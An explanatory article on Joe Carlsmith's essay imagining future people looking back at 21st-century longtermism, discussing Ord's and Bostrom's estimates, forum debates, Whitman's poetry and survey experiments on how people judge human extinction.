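# Joe Carlsmith's essay on future people looking back at 21st-century longtermism

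## The essay and the future it assumes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* on his blog, Hands and Cities, in March 2021. In it, he imagines the inhabitants of a vast and flourishing future looking back at our century, discovering how close their world came to never existing, and recognising the few people of our time who had thought about them. Carlsmith calls this an intuition pump, an imagined case that makes a judgement or a feeling easier to reach without proving it. Here the judgement is longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

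When Carlsmith wrote the essay, he was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he had joined in 2018, and a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford. Before that, according to his CV, he had spent about a year as a research assistant to Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, on Ord's book *The Precipice*. Most of what Carlsmith treats as fact in the essay comes from that book. He also posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Comments on the Forum begin on 22 March. His later audio version runs to 25 minutes.

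The essay has four parts, each opening with a few lines of Walt Whitman. Carlsmith begins with the possible size and value of the future and the astonishment he thinks it deserves. He then imagines people in the far future looking back at the 21st century. The third part is about the kinship a reader can feel with a long-dead writer, and Carlsmith's hope that our descendants might feel it towards some of us. In the last part, he qualifies much of this, calling the whole picture a mix of thought experiment and fantasy and going through ways it could be wrong.

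### The Precipice

Carlsmith states longtermism as three claims: what happens in the long-term future is profoundly important; people in the 21st century can affect it in ways that are foreseeably good and very long-lasting; and doing so should be among the key moral priorities of the day. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the future could matter enormously even if the effects of everything we do fade within a few generations. Carlsmith's example of a lasting effect is reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

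Philosophers call dangers of this kind existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of another disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) includes a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which nobody could ever recover, and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age that lasted centuries and then ended would be terrible, but it would not qualify because the damage would not be permanent.

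"The Precipice" is Ord's name for the period we are living in. Ord argues that for nearly all of humanity's 200,000 years, the worst threats to the species came from nature, and nobody had the means to destroy humanity. That changed with the first atomic bomb. Human power has kept growing since then, while the wisdom and coordination needed to make it safe have grown slowly if at all. Ord's opening example is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American warships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it, but B-59 was also carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

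Ord gives rough estimates of the risk in this period. His best guess for the 20th century is a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse. For the present century he puts existential risk at about one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of getting through four centuries would be (5/6)^4, a little under half, and the chance of getting through ten would be about 16 per cent. So Ord expects the Precipice to last a few centuries at most, until humanity either destroys itself or, as he thinks more likely, brings the risk down and keeps it down.

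Ord says each of the estimates for the separate dangers behind his one in six figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even that margin surprisingly narrow for this subject, and suspected that some of the figures could be off by a factor of ten or more. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on the exact number, but it does require the danger to be serious, unprecedented, and something people can reduce. *The Precipice* also contains a short version of his thought experiment, in which Ord writes that future historians will name this time and schoolchildren will study it.

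### Counting the people to come

Carlsmith's smallest estimate requires no new inventions, only that people keep living on Earth in roughly their present numbers. If the planet stays habitable for a hundred million years, or a million centuries, and supports ten billion people in each century, there will be 10^6 × 10^10 = 10^16 human lives, about a million times the number of people alive today. Carlsmith writes of "hundreds of millions" of years, so he is rounding down, and Ord's figure of roughly a billion years would make the total ten times larger.

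Carlsmith is more interested in a future where our descendants settle other stars. He borrows a calculation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2003 about the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. If it contains ten trillion (10^13) stars and each can support ten billion (10^10) people, then 10^23 people can be alive at the same time. Carlsmith then supposes that a population of this size lasts a hundred billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that is enough time for a billion (10^9) such populations one after another, or 10^32 lives in total.

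Carlsmith's largest figure, 10^58, counts minds that run on computers. It comes from a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, posted on LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment* (Bostrom, 2014). Spacecraft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light can reach a limited number of stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest permanently out of range. Bostrom imagines surrounding each reachable star with a Dyson sphere, a system of solar collectors that captures most of the star's output, and using the energy to run computers close to the physical limit of efficiency. Multiplying the computing power at one star by the number of stars and by the time a typical star keeps shining gives about 10^85 operations. Dividing that total by the computation needed to run a simulated human brain through a hundred years of experience gives the number of lives. *Superintelligence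 8*, a discussion post on the same chapter, includes both totals, which imply about 10^27 operations per life.

The figure rises from 10^32 to 10^58 partly because it moves from biological people to software, and partly because the first figure covers one supercluster while the second covers every part of the universe that anyone could reach. Bostrom regards 10^58 as a lower bound, though it rests on the assumption that there are no other civilisations. A reader commenting under the extract brings up the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "grabby aliens", fast-expanding civilisations whose borders would limit humanity's spread long before the expansion of space did. Carlsmith explicitly makes the same assumption of an empty universe.

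Bostrom illustrates his total of 10^58 lives by writing that if a single teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in one life, the drops would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Carlsmith is warier of such numbers. He thinks that creating wonderful lives is deeply worthwhile, and had defended that view on his blog the week before, but he describes talk of the number of lives as only "a gesture" at what is at stake. We count good human lives because we already understand their value. What people much wiser than us might do with billions of years could be good in ways we are badly placed to anticipate, which is the thought behind his phrase "sublime Utopia". Another comment under Bostrom's extract shows how counting lives could fail, since digital beings might be nearly immortal, copy themselves at will, or live in swarms where the individual is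 not what matters most. It is hard to say what would count as one life in a society like that.

Many people give up on the subject when they see such numbers, and Carlsmith finds their hesitation "very reasonable". The figures are almost impossible to take in. They also tend to evoke a cold, regimented cosmos filled with copies of one approved thing, which many people find repellent. And people suspect that any moral reasoning that uses numbers this large will be distorted or inhuman. A simple calculation supports this suspicion. If an action has one chance in 10^40 of securing a future with 10^58 lives, its expected yield is 10^18 lives. Simple multiplication therefore ranks it above saving everyone now on Earth, even though nobody could measure that probability. JP Addison, commenting on the Forum copy of the essay, called the worry about such reasoning an important crux for longtermism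 and asked for more work on it.

Carlsmith does not try to resolve the problems with multiplying by astronomical numbers. He observes that the case for reducing existential risk need not rest on them, and that Ord supports it from several other moral starting points. Taking a cosmic future seriously also doesn't require letting it override every other concern. But he refuses to dismiss the possibility of such a future just because the numbers are absurdly large. That seems right as far as it goes. If multiplying by these numbers leads to strange conclusions about what to do, that is a reason to distrust multiplication as a guide to action, but it doesn't tell us how big the future might be.

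### The reaction, and what Carlsmith takes for granted

Behind the careful versions of longtermism, Carlsmith thinks, there is something more basic, which he names the "holy sh**" reaction. He sets it out in six steps:

1. There could be a great deal of sentient life in the future, along with other things that matter.
2. It could be amazing, and the people shaping it could be far wiser, more capable and more aware than we are.
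3. That is an enormous amount of potential.
4. If we go extinct, or do something comparable, all of it is lost. So everything depends on one fragile planet with "our nukes and bioweapons and Donald Trumps" and about a century and a half of experience with serious technology.
5. Do other choices we make also affect how that whole future goes?
6. This is extremely important, and a crazy time to be alive.

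The argument in this list has gaps. The first two steps and the fourth are claims about the world, the third is mostly amazement, and the fifth is a question that Carlsmith leaves open. If the answer is yes, longtermists have more to care about than survival, because a future could last a very long time and still be much worse than it might have been. The sixth step moves from facts to a claim about importance. Carlsmith offers no separate premise to justify this move, and seems to think that someone who has really taken in the first four steps will not need one.

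The dangers Carlsmith names are nuclear weapons, biological weapons and a kind of political leader. He does not mention the risk from artificial intelligence, and digital minds appear only as possible inhabitants of the future. This is a little surprising, since his picture comes from Ord's book *The Precipice*. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord restates the book's estimates for the hundred years ahead as one in a thousand for nuclear war, one in thirty for pandemics, and one in ten for AI whose goals conflict with ours. AI was the largest danger in the book and accounted for more than half of the total risk. Carlsmith knew the subject well, and his long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is dated April 2021, one month after the essay. The thought experiment works the same way whichever danger the reader has in mind.

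The essay depends on an empirical picture, a set of factual claims that Carlsmith adopts from Ord and does not defend. One of them is that the future is very large in expectation, meaning on an average of all the ways things might go, weighted by their likelihood. This is a stronger claim than that the future could be large. If existential risk stayed at one in six in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, and the 10^16 lives on Earth would shrink to about fifty billion. To last a million centuries on average, people would have to get the risk down to around one in a million per century and keep it there. The average therefore depends heavily on the chance that humanity leaves the Precipice alive and stays safe afterwards.

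Carlsmith also assumes that this future is good in expectation, that the danger to it is greater now than at any earlier time in human history, and that people who try to reduce the danger can make a meaningful difference. He admits that this is "granting a lot". A sceptic could fairly reply that anyone who believed all of it would already be a longtermist, and that believing it is the hard part. Carlsmith sets this objection aside and writes for readers who accept the assumptions but still say "meh".

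Carlsmith makes further assumptions about the future from which people look back. Humanity's descendants spread through the stars and do profoundly good things there for hundreds of billions of years. They can see that the risks of the 21st century were real, and that responsible people could have foreseen how to reduce them. He also assumes that if humanity had failed, no other species, on Earth or elsewhere, would ever have built anything comparable. This last assumption means that everything the descendants value once depended on a single planet, whereas our extinction might otherwise have meant the loss of one civilisation among many.

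## What the future people see when they look back

Carlsmith's thought experiment in *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* assumes that our descendants have done great good for hundreds of billions of years. The reader can then think of the future as a time when people live and have something to lose, rather than as a forecast. "For concreteness", Carlsmith pictures complex civilisations full of wonderful forms of conscious life, but he immediately warns that this picture may mislead. He needs the reader to accept that things went well, but leaves open what the good things were.

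Carlsmith assumes that the risks were real and that people could have foreseen and reduced them. The outcome therefore depended on what people did as well as on luck, and their descendants can credit or blame them. If the descendants learned instead that a huge asteroid had just missed the Earth, and that nobody at the time could have seen or stopped it, they might shudder, but they would have no special reason to care what people of our time thought or did.

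### Could another species have done it?

The assumption that no other species would have built anything comparable is easier to doubt. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* expected some other species to do the same if humans became extinct. If so, the 21st century was a narrow escape for humanity, but the universe might have filled with life even if humans had died out.

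On the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald wondered why people who see no reason to favour their own species worry so much about human extinction and so little about the extinction of other animals. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only 4 to 13 million years ago, a short time compared with the billions of years in Carlsmith's picture. Nobody knows what the western black rhinoceros might have become in a billion years if people had not wiped it out. Grunewald suggested that perhaps we should worry about orangutan extinction at least half as much as our own.

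Jack Malde replied that longtermists care about human extinction because of what humans could do, such as settle the stars, enhance themselves, and end the suffering of wild animals. But if orangutans died out, Malde argued, another species could take over their space. Malde, a utilitarian, thought the extinction of non-human animals would probably be good in the long run, since many may have bad lives and people exploit them so easily, but was unsure whether anyone should try to cause it. Grunewald objected that Malde was judging by a future that is good for humans, and that an equally great future for orangutans might be full of "juicy fruit & sturdy branches".

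If orangutans could one day give rise to a spacefaring civilisation, that is a reason to protect them. It also means that human extinction would destroy less than Carlsmith supposes, because another species might take our place. There would be time for this, since a hundred million years is at least seven times as long as the period since our split with chimpanzees. But chimpanzees have had as long as we have since that split, and they have not built a civilisation. Grunewald conceded that how likely another species is to replace us depends on how rare an event human evolution was, and did not claim to know.

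Grunewald's point about fruit and branches is harder for Carlsmith to dismiss. Grunewald doubts that anyone can compare what is good for one species with what is good for another. If so, it makes little sense to say that no other species would have built a future of comparable value, though it could still be true that none would have built one of comparable scale. Grunewald did see some merit in the idea of humans as stewards, the species most likely to be able to secure a good future for all the others. On that view, human extinction would be a loss for other species too, including orangutans. MichaelA, who joined the thread a month later, also thought it made sense to focus on humans for many purposes, because they are currently the only moral agents.

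### From the whole cosmos to one planet

Looking back, humanity's descendants first watch life and consciousness throughout the cosmos "rewind and un-bloom", shrinking until only a single planet remains, "a fleck of dust". Telling the story of humanity's expansion in this order makes it easier to picture at each step, because it moves towards somewhere familiar instead of towards numbers like 10^32. It also shows how much depended on that one planet.

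Carlsmith borrows the name "ancient earth" for this planet from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI writer who founded LessWrong. He gives the date as 2015, so he may have in mind Yudkowsky's long fan-fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which the fan-culture wiki Fanlore dates from 2010 to March 2015. The people of ancient Egypt had no idea that they were ancient, and the name puts us in the same position. Readers used to thinking of the present as the latest point in history have to think of it as very nearly the earliest.

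Carlsmith then pictures the same reversal as a time-lapse film of an enormous tree. Its leaves fill the sky with "something lush and vast and shining", and it shrinks back through billions of years to one fragile seed. A tree is alive and no two of its branches are the same, unlike the cold, regimented cosmos that puts many people off. A seed is also a familiar example of something that matters almost entirely for what may grow from it. Someone could crush it and see almost nothing lost. The comparison is imperfect because a real tree scatters thousands of seeds and can spare most of them, whereas Carlsmith's has only one, since he assumes that no other species could have grown another.

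The descendants zoom in on the seed, the period just after the industrial revolution. They find ignorance, folly and suffering, and extreme danger to everything that came later. But they also find living conditions starting to get much better, and people gaining a clearer idea of what humanity might achieve.

Carlsmith quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that our descendants will marvel at "how perilous our infancy, how humble our beginnings". The line comes from the closing passage of Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which Gilster (2006) reprints in *Carl Sagan Remembered*. Sagan had wanted one of the Voyager spacecraft to turn its camera round after passing the outer planets, and the book is named after the resulting photograph, in which the Earth is a single point. In a radio interview that a reader posted beneath Gilster's tribute, Sagan called it "a mote of dust in a sunbeam",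 which is very close to Carlsmith's fleck. In the book's last lines, people on many worlds strain to find that dot in their skies, whereas Carlsmith imagines descendants looking back through time.

The word "infancy" fits the timescale. If humanity lasts a hundred billion years and we scale that to an eighty-year life, our species' 200,000 years so far take up less than the first hour and a half. The word also suggests affection, since adults who learn how nearly they died as babies don't usually despise the baby. Sagan also assumes less than Carlsmith. "Whatever other life may be", he writes, the only humans in the universe come from Earth, so the descendants he imagines can marvel at how vulnerable humanity's potential once was without believing that the universe would otherwise have stayed empty.

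Carlsmith puts their reaction more informally: "Whoa. Basically all of history, the whole thing, all of everything, almost didn't happen." Another LessWrong commenter objected to "almost", arguing that a future civilisation will be able to work out what happened on all the planets like ours across the multiverse, and will find that its own history mostly didn't happen. That is more pessimistic than Ord's estimates, on which humanity is more likely than not to avoid existential catastrophe. But "almost" is a natural word even when the odds are good. Somebody who survives a round of Russian roulette would say that they almost died, and their risk was one in six, the same as Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe this century.

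The descendants then think about what would have been missing, such as discoveries, love affairs, friendships, dances and bonfires, as well as history books, memorials, funerals and songs. Carlsmith says only that what they have is "somewhat akin, perhaps" to these, because he does not claim to know what their lives contain. The list still conveys the loss in a way that a count of lives cannot, because a reader can imagine losing a friendship, and because the descendants or their ancestors have actually had these things. Funerals and memorials belong on the list because they show that people had something worth mourning.

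The passage ends with the people alive at the time. Carlsmith writes that some ten billion humans "held the whole thing in their hands" and that "they barely noticed". Earlier in the passage, the Earth's smallness makes it seem precious and fragile, but here smallness describes what its people were paying attention to.

### Seneca and Whitman

Carlsmith then considers how the descendants might feel about the few people who did notice. He calls the feeling "shared reality", the sense that someone from the past, writing about or to people in the future, saw the same basic situation the reader sees. Psychologists and people who practise Circling, a kind of group conversation, also use the phrase, but Carlsmith doesn't necessarily mean the same thing by it.

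His first example is the Roman philosopher Seneca, in a passage he takes from *The Precipice*. Almost 2,000 years ago, Seneca wrote that even a lifetime devoted entirely to the sky would be too short to investigate it, and that the knowledge would unfold "only through long successive ages". Carlsmith feels like telling him, "Yep. You got the basic picture right." Seneca was right about how little he knew and how long the work would take, though he predicts no particular discovery in this passage. We can confirm that he was right because we live after so much of that work. In the same way, the descendants would know how large the future turned out to be, while a longtermist of our time could only have seen that it might be large.

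While Seneca writes about later generations, the American poet Walt Whitman addresses them directly, and Carlsmith finds the feeling he gets from Whitman "less epistemic, and more interpersonal". Carlsmith's main example is *Crossing Brooklyn Ferry*, a poem about the boat between Manhattan and Brooklyn. Whitman rode it "almost daily" in the 1850s and 1860s, according to an encyclopedia entry on the poem. He starts the poem by greeting the tide and the clouds "face to face". He looks at the crowd going home, and then thinks of the passengers who will cross fifty years later, a hundred years later, or "ever so many hundred years hence".

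Whitman then changes tense, writing that "just as you feel" on seeing the river and sky, "so I felt". The reader is in the present and the poet in the past, as though he were already dead and the reader were on deck. He later describes future people as "others who look back on me because I look'd forward to them". Carlsmith doesn't quote this line, though it is closer to the idea of his essay than any line he does quote. The "because" is fairly modest in Whitman's case, since we look back at him because he wrote us a poem. But if longtermists really did help to prevent a catastrophe, future people would exist partly because somebody had looked forward.

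Whitman wrote the poem in the decades before the Brooklyn Bridge, according to Wikipedia's *Crossing Brooklyn Ferry*, and he wrongly imagined later readers gazing at "numberless masts". Few people see masts there now, but the tide and the sunset remain, and the mistake does little to weaken the feeling that he saw what we see. He also admits his faults. He confesses that he "lied, stole, grudg'd" and suspects that his great thoughts were really meagre. After this, he writes, "Closer yet I approach you", and tells the reader, "I consider'd long and seriously of you before you were born." The essay's opening epigraph comes from the same part of the poem, where Whitman suggests that he may be "as good as looking at you now".

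In "Full of Life Now", the poet and the reader change places. Whitman, forty years old in 1859, calls himself "compact, visible" and addresses someone a century or more away, whom his poems are seeking. By the time that person reads the poem, Whitman is invisible, and the reader is "compact, visible" and seeking him. Carlsmith uses the 1860 version, in which the reader imagines how happy they would be if the poet could "become your lover". Whitman changed the lover to a "loving comrade" in the 1867 edition of *Leaves of Grass*, and to "comrade" by the 1871–72 edition. The 1860 version is the most intimate of the three, and it suits a feeling that Carlsmith describes as interpersonal.

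Three of the essay's four parts open with lines from "So Long!", the poem in *Leaves of Grass* in which Whitman says goodbye to his readers. Whitman announces the people and the justice to come, faster and faster, until he breaks off: "I foresee too much, it means more than I thought". Carlsmith puts this line above his account of the "holy sh**" reaction, which is much the same. In the next line Whitman feels that he is dying, and soon afterwards he scatters seed and leaves its growth "to ages and ages yet". The Walt Whitman Archive's *So Long!*, a scholarly entry on the poem, finds anxiety in this passage, because the seed drops in the dirt and may come to nothing. Carlsmith doesn't quote these lines, but what he hopes to leave to the future may also come to nothing. In the poem's first version, from 1860, Whitman also asks his successors to surpass him and calls himself "the preparer of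 things farther onward".

### Eyes meeting

Carlsmith then puts his readers in Whitman's position. We look back at Whitman and find that he was looking towards us. If the future goes well, our descendants might look back at the centuries after the industrial revolution and find people who, despite many distractions, had done some simple calculations and realized they were living near the beginning of something immense. Carlsmith hopes our descendants would feel shared reality with those people, and with many others throughout history who thought about the whole future in their own ways.

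Whitman is certain that somebody will be there to read him, and he includes "the certainty of others" among the things that sustain him on the ferry. Seneca, too, writes that the time "will come" when people learn what he could not. The people in Carlsmith's picture have no such certainty, and have noticed that the future "is in need of protection".

Carlsmith's imagined descendants offer encouragement and advice. "Yes. You can see it," they say. "Don't look away. Don't forget. Don't mess up." They urge their ancestors to go slow and be careful, and add, "It's really possible." None of this would help anyone choose between preventing a pandemic and preventing a nuclear war. "It's really possible" would be informative if it came from people living in that future, but these descendants know it only because Carlsmith assumed it at the start. At the end of "So Long!", Whitman asks his readers,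 "do not forget me". In the essay, the later people ask the earlier ones to remember a future that hasn't happened yet.

Finally, Carlsmith imagines the descendants looking back at ancestors who are looking forward at them: "I imagine eyes meeting." Neither side can really see the other, because the descendants would have only surviving records and we have only our imagination. Whitman acknowledges this in the essay's opening quotation, where he is as good as looking at us "for all you cannot see me".

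## What the image is for, and whether it works

Carlsmith wrote *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* for the "meh" reader, so he doesn't try to persuade doubters. Some of them dispute particular factual claims. Others follow a rule of thumb that he paraphrases as "arguments, they can convince you of any old thing", and think it safest to ignore nearly all arguments. He allows that even a vague reluctance may reflect real uncertainty. To change a doubter's mind, he would need evidence about the size of the future or the dangers to it, which an imagined scene doesn't provide.

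Carlsmith thinks the "meh" reader is making a mistake, and that something like the "holy sh**" reaction is appropriate if the picture is even roughly right. He also thinks it's important to stay in touch with that reaction while learning more and deciding cautiously what to do. Imagining future people looking back is his way of making the reaction "intuitively accessible". Someone can know that a risk is one in six and feel very little, then feel much more when they hold a die and think about what happens if it lands on six, even though their belief about the risk hasn't changed.

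Carlsmith says that the look back is neither a forecast nor an argument. He supposes that the flourishing future comes about without saying how likely it is, and he doesn't give the unmoved reader premises that lead to a conclusion. An intuition pump can succeed without either, if the reader imagines the case and has the intended reaction. But a vivid enough story can produce a reaction that nothing justifies. "We should not say 'meh'" is still a claim, so it is worth asking whether the image gives anyone a reason to accept it.

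### The argument the image suggests

Carlsmith does not set out the following argument. It is a reconstruction of the reasoning that a reader might take from the image:

1. People in a flourishing far future who knew the facts would be astonished at our time.
2. Their astonishment would be fitting, meaning that it would be the right response to those facts.
3. We can see the same stakes from our end.
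4. So a similar reaction is fitting for us now.

The opening premise is a guess about the psychology of beings who may be nothing like us. Carlsmith concedes that future people need not think in our terms or share our narratives, and that different things may stand out to them. Our own behaviour gives some reason to doubt the premise, since few people think about Vasili Arkhipov, whose refusal to agree to a nuclear launch in 1962 may be the reason many of them were born. But the argument doesn't need this premise. It depends on whether astonishment would be the right response to what future people know. If they were bored by their origins, we could say that they were missing something, as Carlsmith says of the "meh" reader.

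Future people probably would have reason to be astonished when they look back at our century, though how much depends on how likely humanity was to survive. If survival was almost certain, they have little to marvel at. Suppose instead that the LessWrong commenter who preferred "mostly didn't happen" is right, and that only one planet like ours in a thousand succeeds. The people of a successful planet then have even more reason for amazement than Carlsmith gives them, but we have much less reason to expect that our descendants will be there to feel it.

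Only survivors can look back, so anyone who studies the 21st century from the far future will find that humanity came through it, whether the risk was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. To learn how dangerous the century was, they would need other evidence, such as records of near misses. Carlsmith assumes they have this evidence. He also admits, in one short sentence near the end, that there may be no future people to see us.

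A reader inclined to say "meh" can more easily resist the claim that we can see the same stakes. Our descendants know how things turned out, while we have only probabilities. A lottery winner's amazement gives other ticket holders no reason to be amazed. Carlsmith could answer that our descendants would be reacting to what was at stake, which doesn't depend on the result. Someone holding a newborn doesn't know whether the child will live to ninety, but is still right to be careful. On this reading, we should share our descendants' sense of importance, but with worry instead of the relief they would feel.

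There is a further difference between them and us, and I think it does more damage to the argument than the uncertainty does.

The descendants exist, so when they imagine their world never happening, they imagine losing things they have. But if humanity dies out, nobody is deprived of friends or bonfires, because the people who would have had them never exist. Similarly, someone whose parents met on a delayed train may well be amazed by it, but nobody mourns the children of couples who never met because their trains ran on time. So a reader who thinks that failing to create happy people harms no one can agree that the descendants' astonishment is fitting and still say "meh" today about whether they will exist.

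Many people seem undecided on this point. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Those who agreed more strongly were somewhat more likely to think human extinction bad. Imagining future people looking back makes the value of creating happy lives easier to feel, because it starts with people who already have such lives, but it gives no new reason to believe in that value. It should therefore work better on readers who are unmoved because the far future is abstract than on readers with a considered view about who can be harmed.

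### How people judge extinction

Experiments on attitudes to extinction give some idea of why people are unmoved, although none of them tested Carlsmith's image. Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

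Measured in deaths, the step from nobody dying to 80 per cent dying is four times as large as the step from 80 per cent to everyone. Anyone who thinks the second step is worse must be giving weight to something besides the number of deaths, such as the loss of humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues say these people find extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers gave each of 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

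| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the plain version were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. The oddest result is that people in both countries were nearly twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad for zebras as for humans. Schubert and colleagues think that sympathy for human victims draws attention to the immediate deaths and away from everything that would have come later. If so, Carlsmith's list of friendships, dances and bonfires may be a sensible choice, because it gives future people some of the vividness that the victims of a catastrophe already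 have.

In the version with the highest figures, participants read that survivors would eventually enjoy a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. But the 183 Americans in the earlier survey thought that, if humanity survived, the future would be only slightly better than the present. Much of what looks like indifference to extinction therefore seems to come from not thinking about the long run, or not expecting much of it. The "meh" response is different because it comes from someone who has thought about the long run and expects a great deal of it.

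The closest match to Carlsmith's reader is the 23 per cent of British participants who read about the wonderful future and still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference. The match is loose, because they were only supposing that the future would be wonderful, and a person can care deeply about the future and still judge the deaths of billions to be worse. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so the wording changed more than the quality of the future.

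Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95 per cent did when they read about the better future, a difference that could be due to chance. They apparently already had in mind what humanity might lose.

Believing that extinction is uniquely bad does not necessarily change what someone wants done about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But another American sample ranked it sixth on average out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education,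 homelessness, and law and order.

These people thought extinction was a real possibility. The median estimate of its likelihood this century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese respondents. Among the Americans, 92 per cent said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the very highest priority, the median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China.

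The researchers then tried to lower that threshold. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The comparison makes the scale of extinction more obvious, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. All the participants also divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction). The averages were 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who hadn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

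In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and 85 per cent of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The trained participants' average priority for extinction was −0.69, against −0.68 for untrained participants. Their median threshold hardly changed, but their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the untrained group. As a result, 77 per cent of the trained participants thought extinction less likely than their own threshold required, against 61 per cent of the others, which was the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted.

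They suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but allow that participants may not have applied the lesson to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. They also did not closely examine how strongly people favour those already alive, or whether people doubted that anyone could find effective measures.

This fits Carlsmith's suspicion that unmoved readers need something other than better arithmetic, but it is not evidence that an image would do better. The participants were also not clear cases of "meh", because nobody asked them to accept a future on a cosmic scale. Nor did the median American in the first survey seem indifferent to extinction, since they thought that 11 per cent of global income should go towards reducing the risk, compared with the 2 per cent they believed it received.

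### Speaking for the future

A group of mostly Japanese researchers has tried something closer to Carlsmith's method. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed an approach called Future Design, in which people play the part of a future generation while making decisions in the present. *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) tested it with a game in which small groups chose between a larger payment for themselves and a sustainable option that protected the groups after them. In the ordinary game, 28 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 per cent when one member spoke for future generations.

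Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, used a similar game for individuals, with 97 students. The first player might choose between 3,600 tokens, which reduces both of the next player's options by 900, and 2,700 tokens, which leaves the next player with the same choice. Before deciding, some students imagined being the next player and said what they would want the current one to do. They chose the sustainable option 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for the other students. The evidence is weaker than it appears from those percentages, because each student made 36 choices, and comparing students rather than choices gave a p-value of 0.07. The exercise seemed to help most when earlier players had left little to protect, which is when the other students tended to give up on the sustainable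 option.

Imagining the future also affected opinions about a real policy. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, surveyed 950 people in Taiwan and asked about half of them to imagine taking a time machine to 2050 and write down what they found. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over no carbon tax by 11 to 13 percentage points. However, after the imagined return, the researchers also told this group that they now represented future generations and that present emissions affect the future climate, which may explain some of the increase. Kuo and colleagues also mention that taking the part of a future generation had little effect on city dwellers in Bangladesh in one study, and in another did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

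Two experiments in Kochi, a rural prefecture in Japan, come closest to the look back Carlsmith imagines, because the participants began by judging the past. Nakagawa, Kotani and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational retrospective viewpoints and individual preferences of policies for future*, gave residents a newspaper article from 30 years earlier about Monju, an experimental nuclear reactor that the government abandoned in 2016. The residents wrote down what they would have wanted people at the time to do. They then considered five policies for the local forests as if they were living in 2046, discussed them in groups, and chose again from the perspective of the present. Other residents considered the same policies without judging the past or imagining themselves in the future.

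In the final choice, 70 per cent of participants who had looked back favoured one of the two policies that Nakagawa and colleagues classed as breaking with the status quo, against 52 per cent of the comparison group. Part of the gap arose because the comparison group became more cautious during its discussions. Choosing one of these two policies also did not necessarily mean favouring future generations, since the researchers had designed every policy to have advantages and drawbacks.

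Carlsmith takes readers through much the same steps when he has them look back at Seneca and Whitman and then imagine our descendants looking back at us. Nakagawa and colleagues picked the Monju article to stir regret, while Carlsmith hopes for astonishment and fellow feeling. One of the two opinions in the article was that the country should persevere with the reactor because it would help Japan in the long run. A supporter of Monju in the 1980s could easily have pictured grateful descendants, and would have found the picture just as convincing as a supporter of a better cause does.

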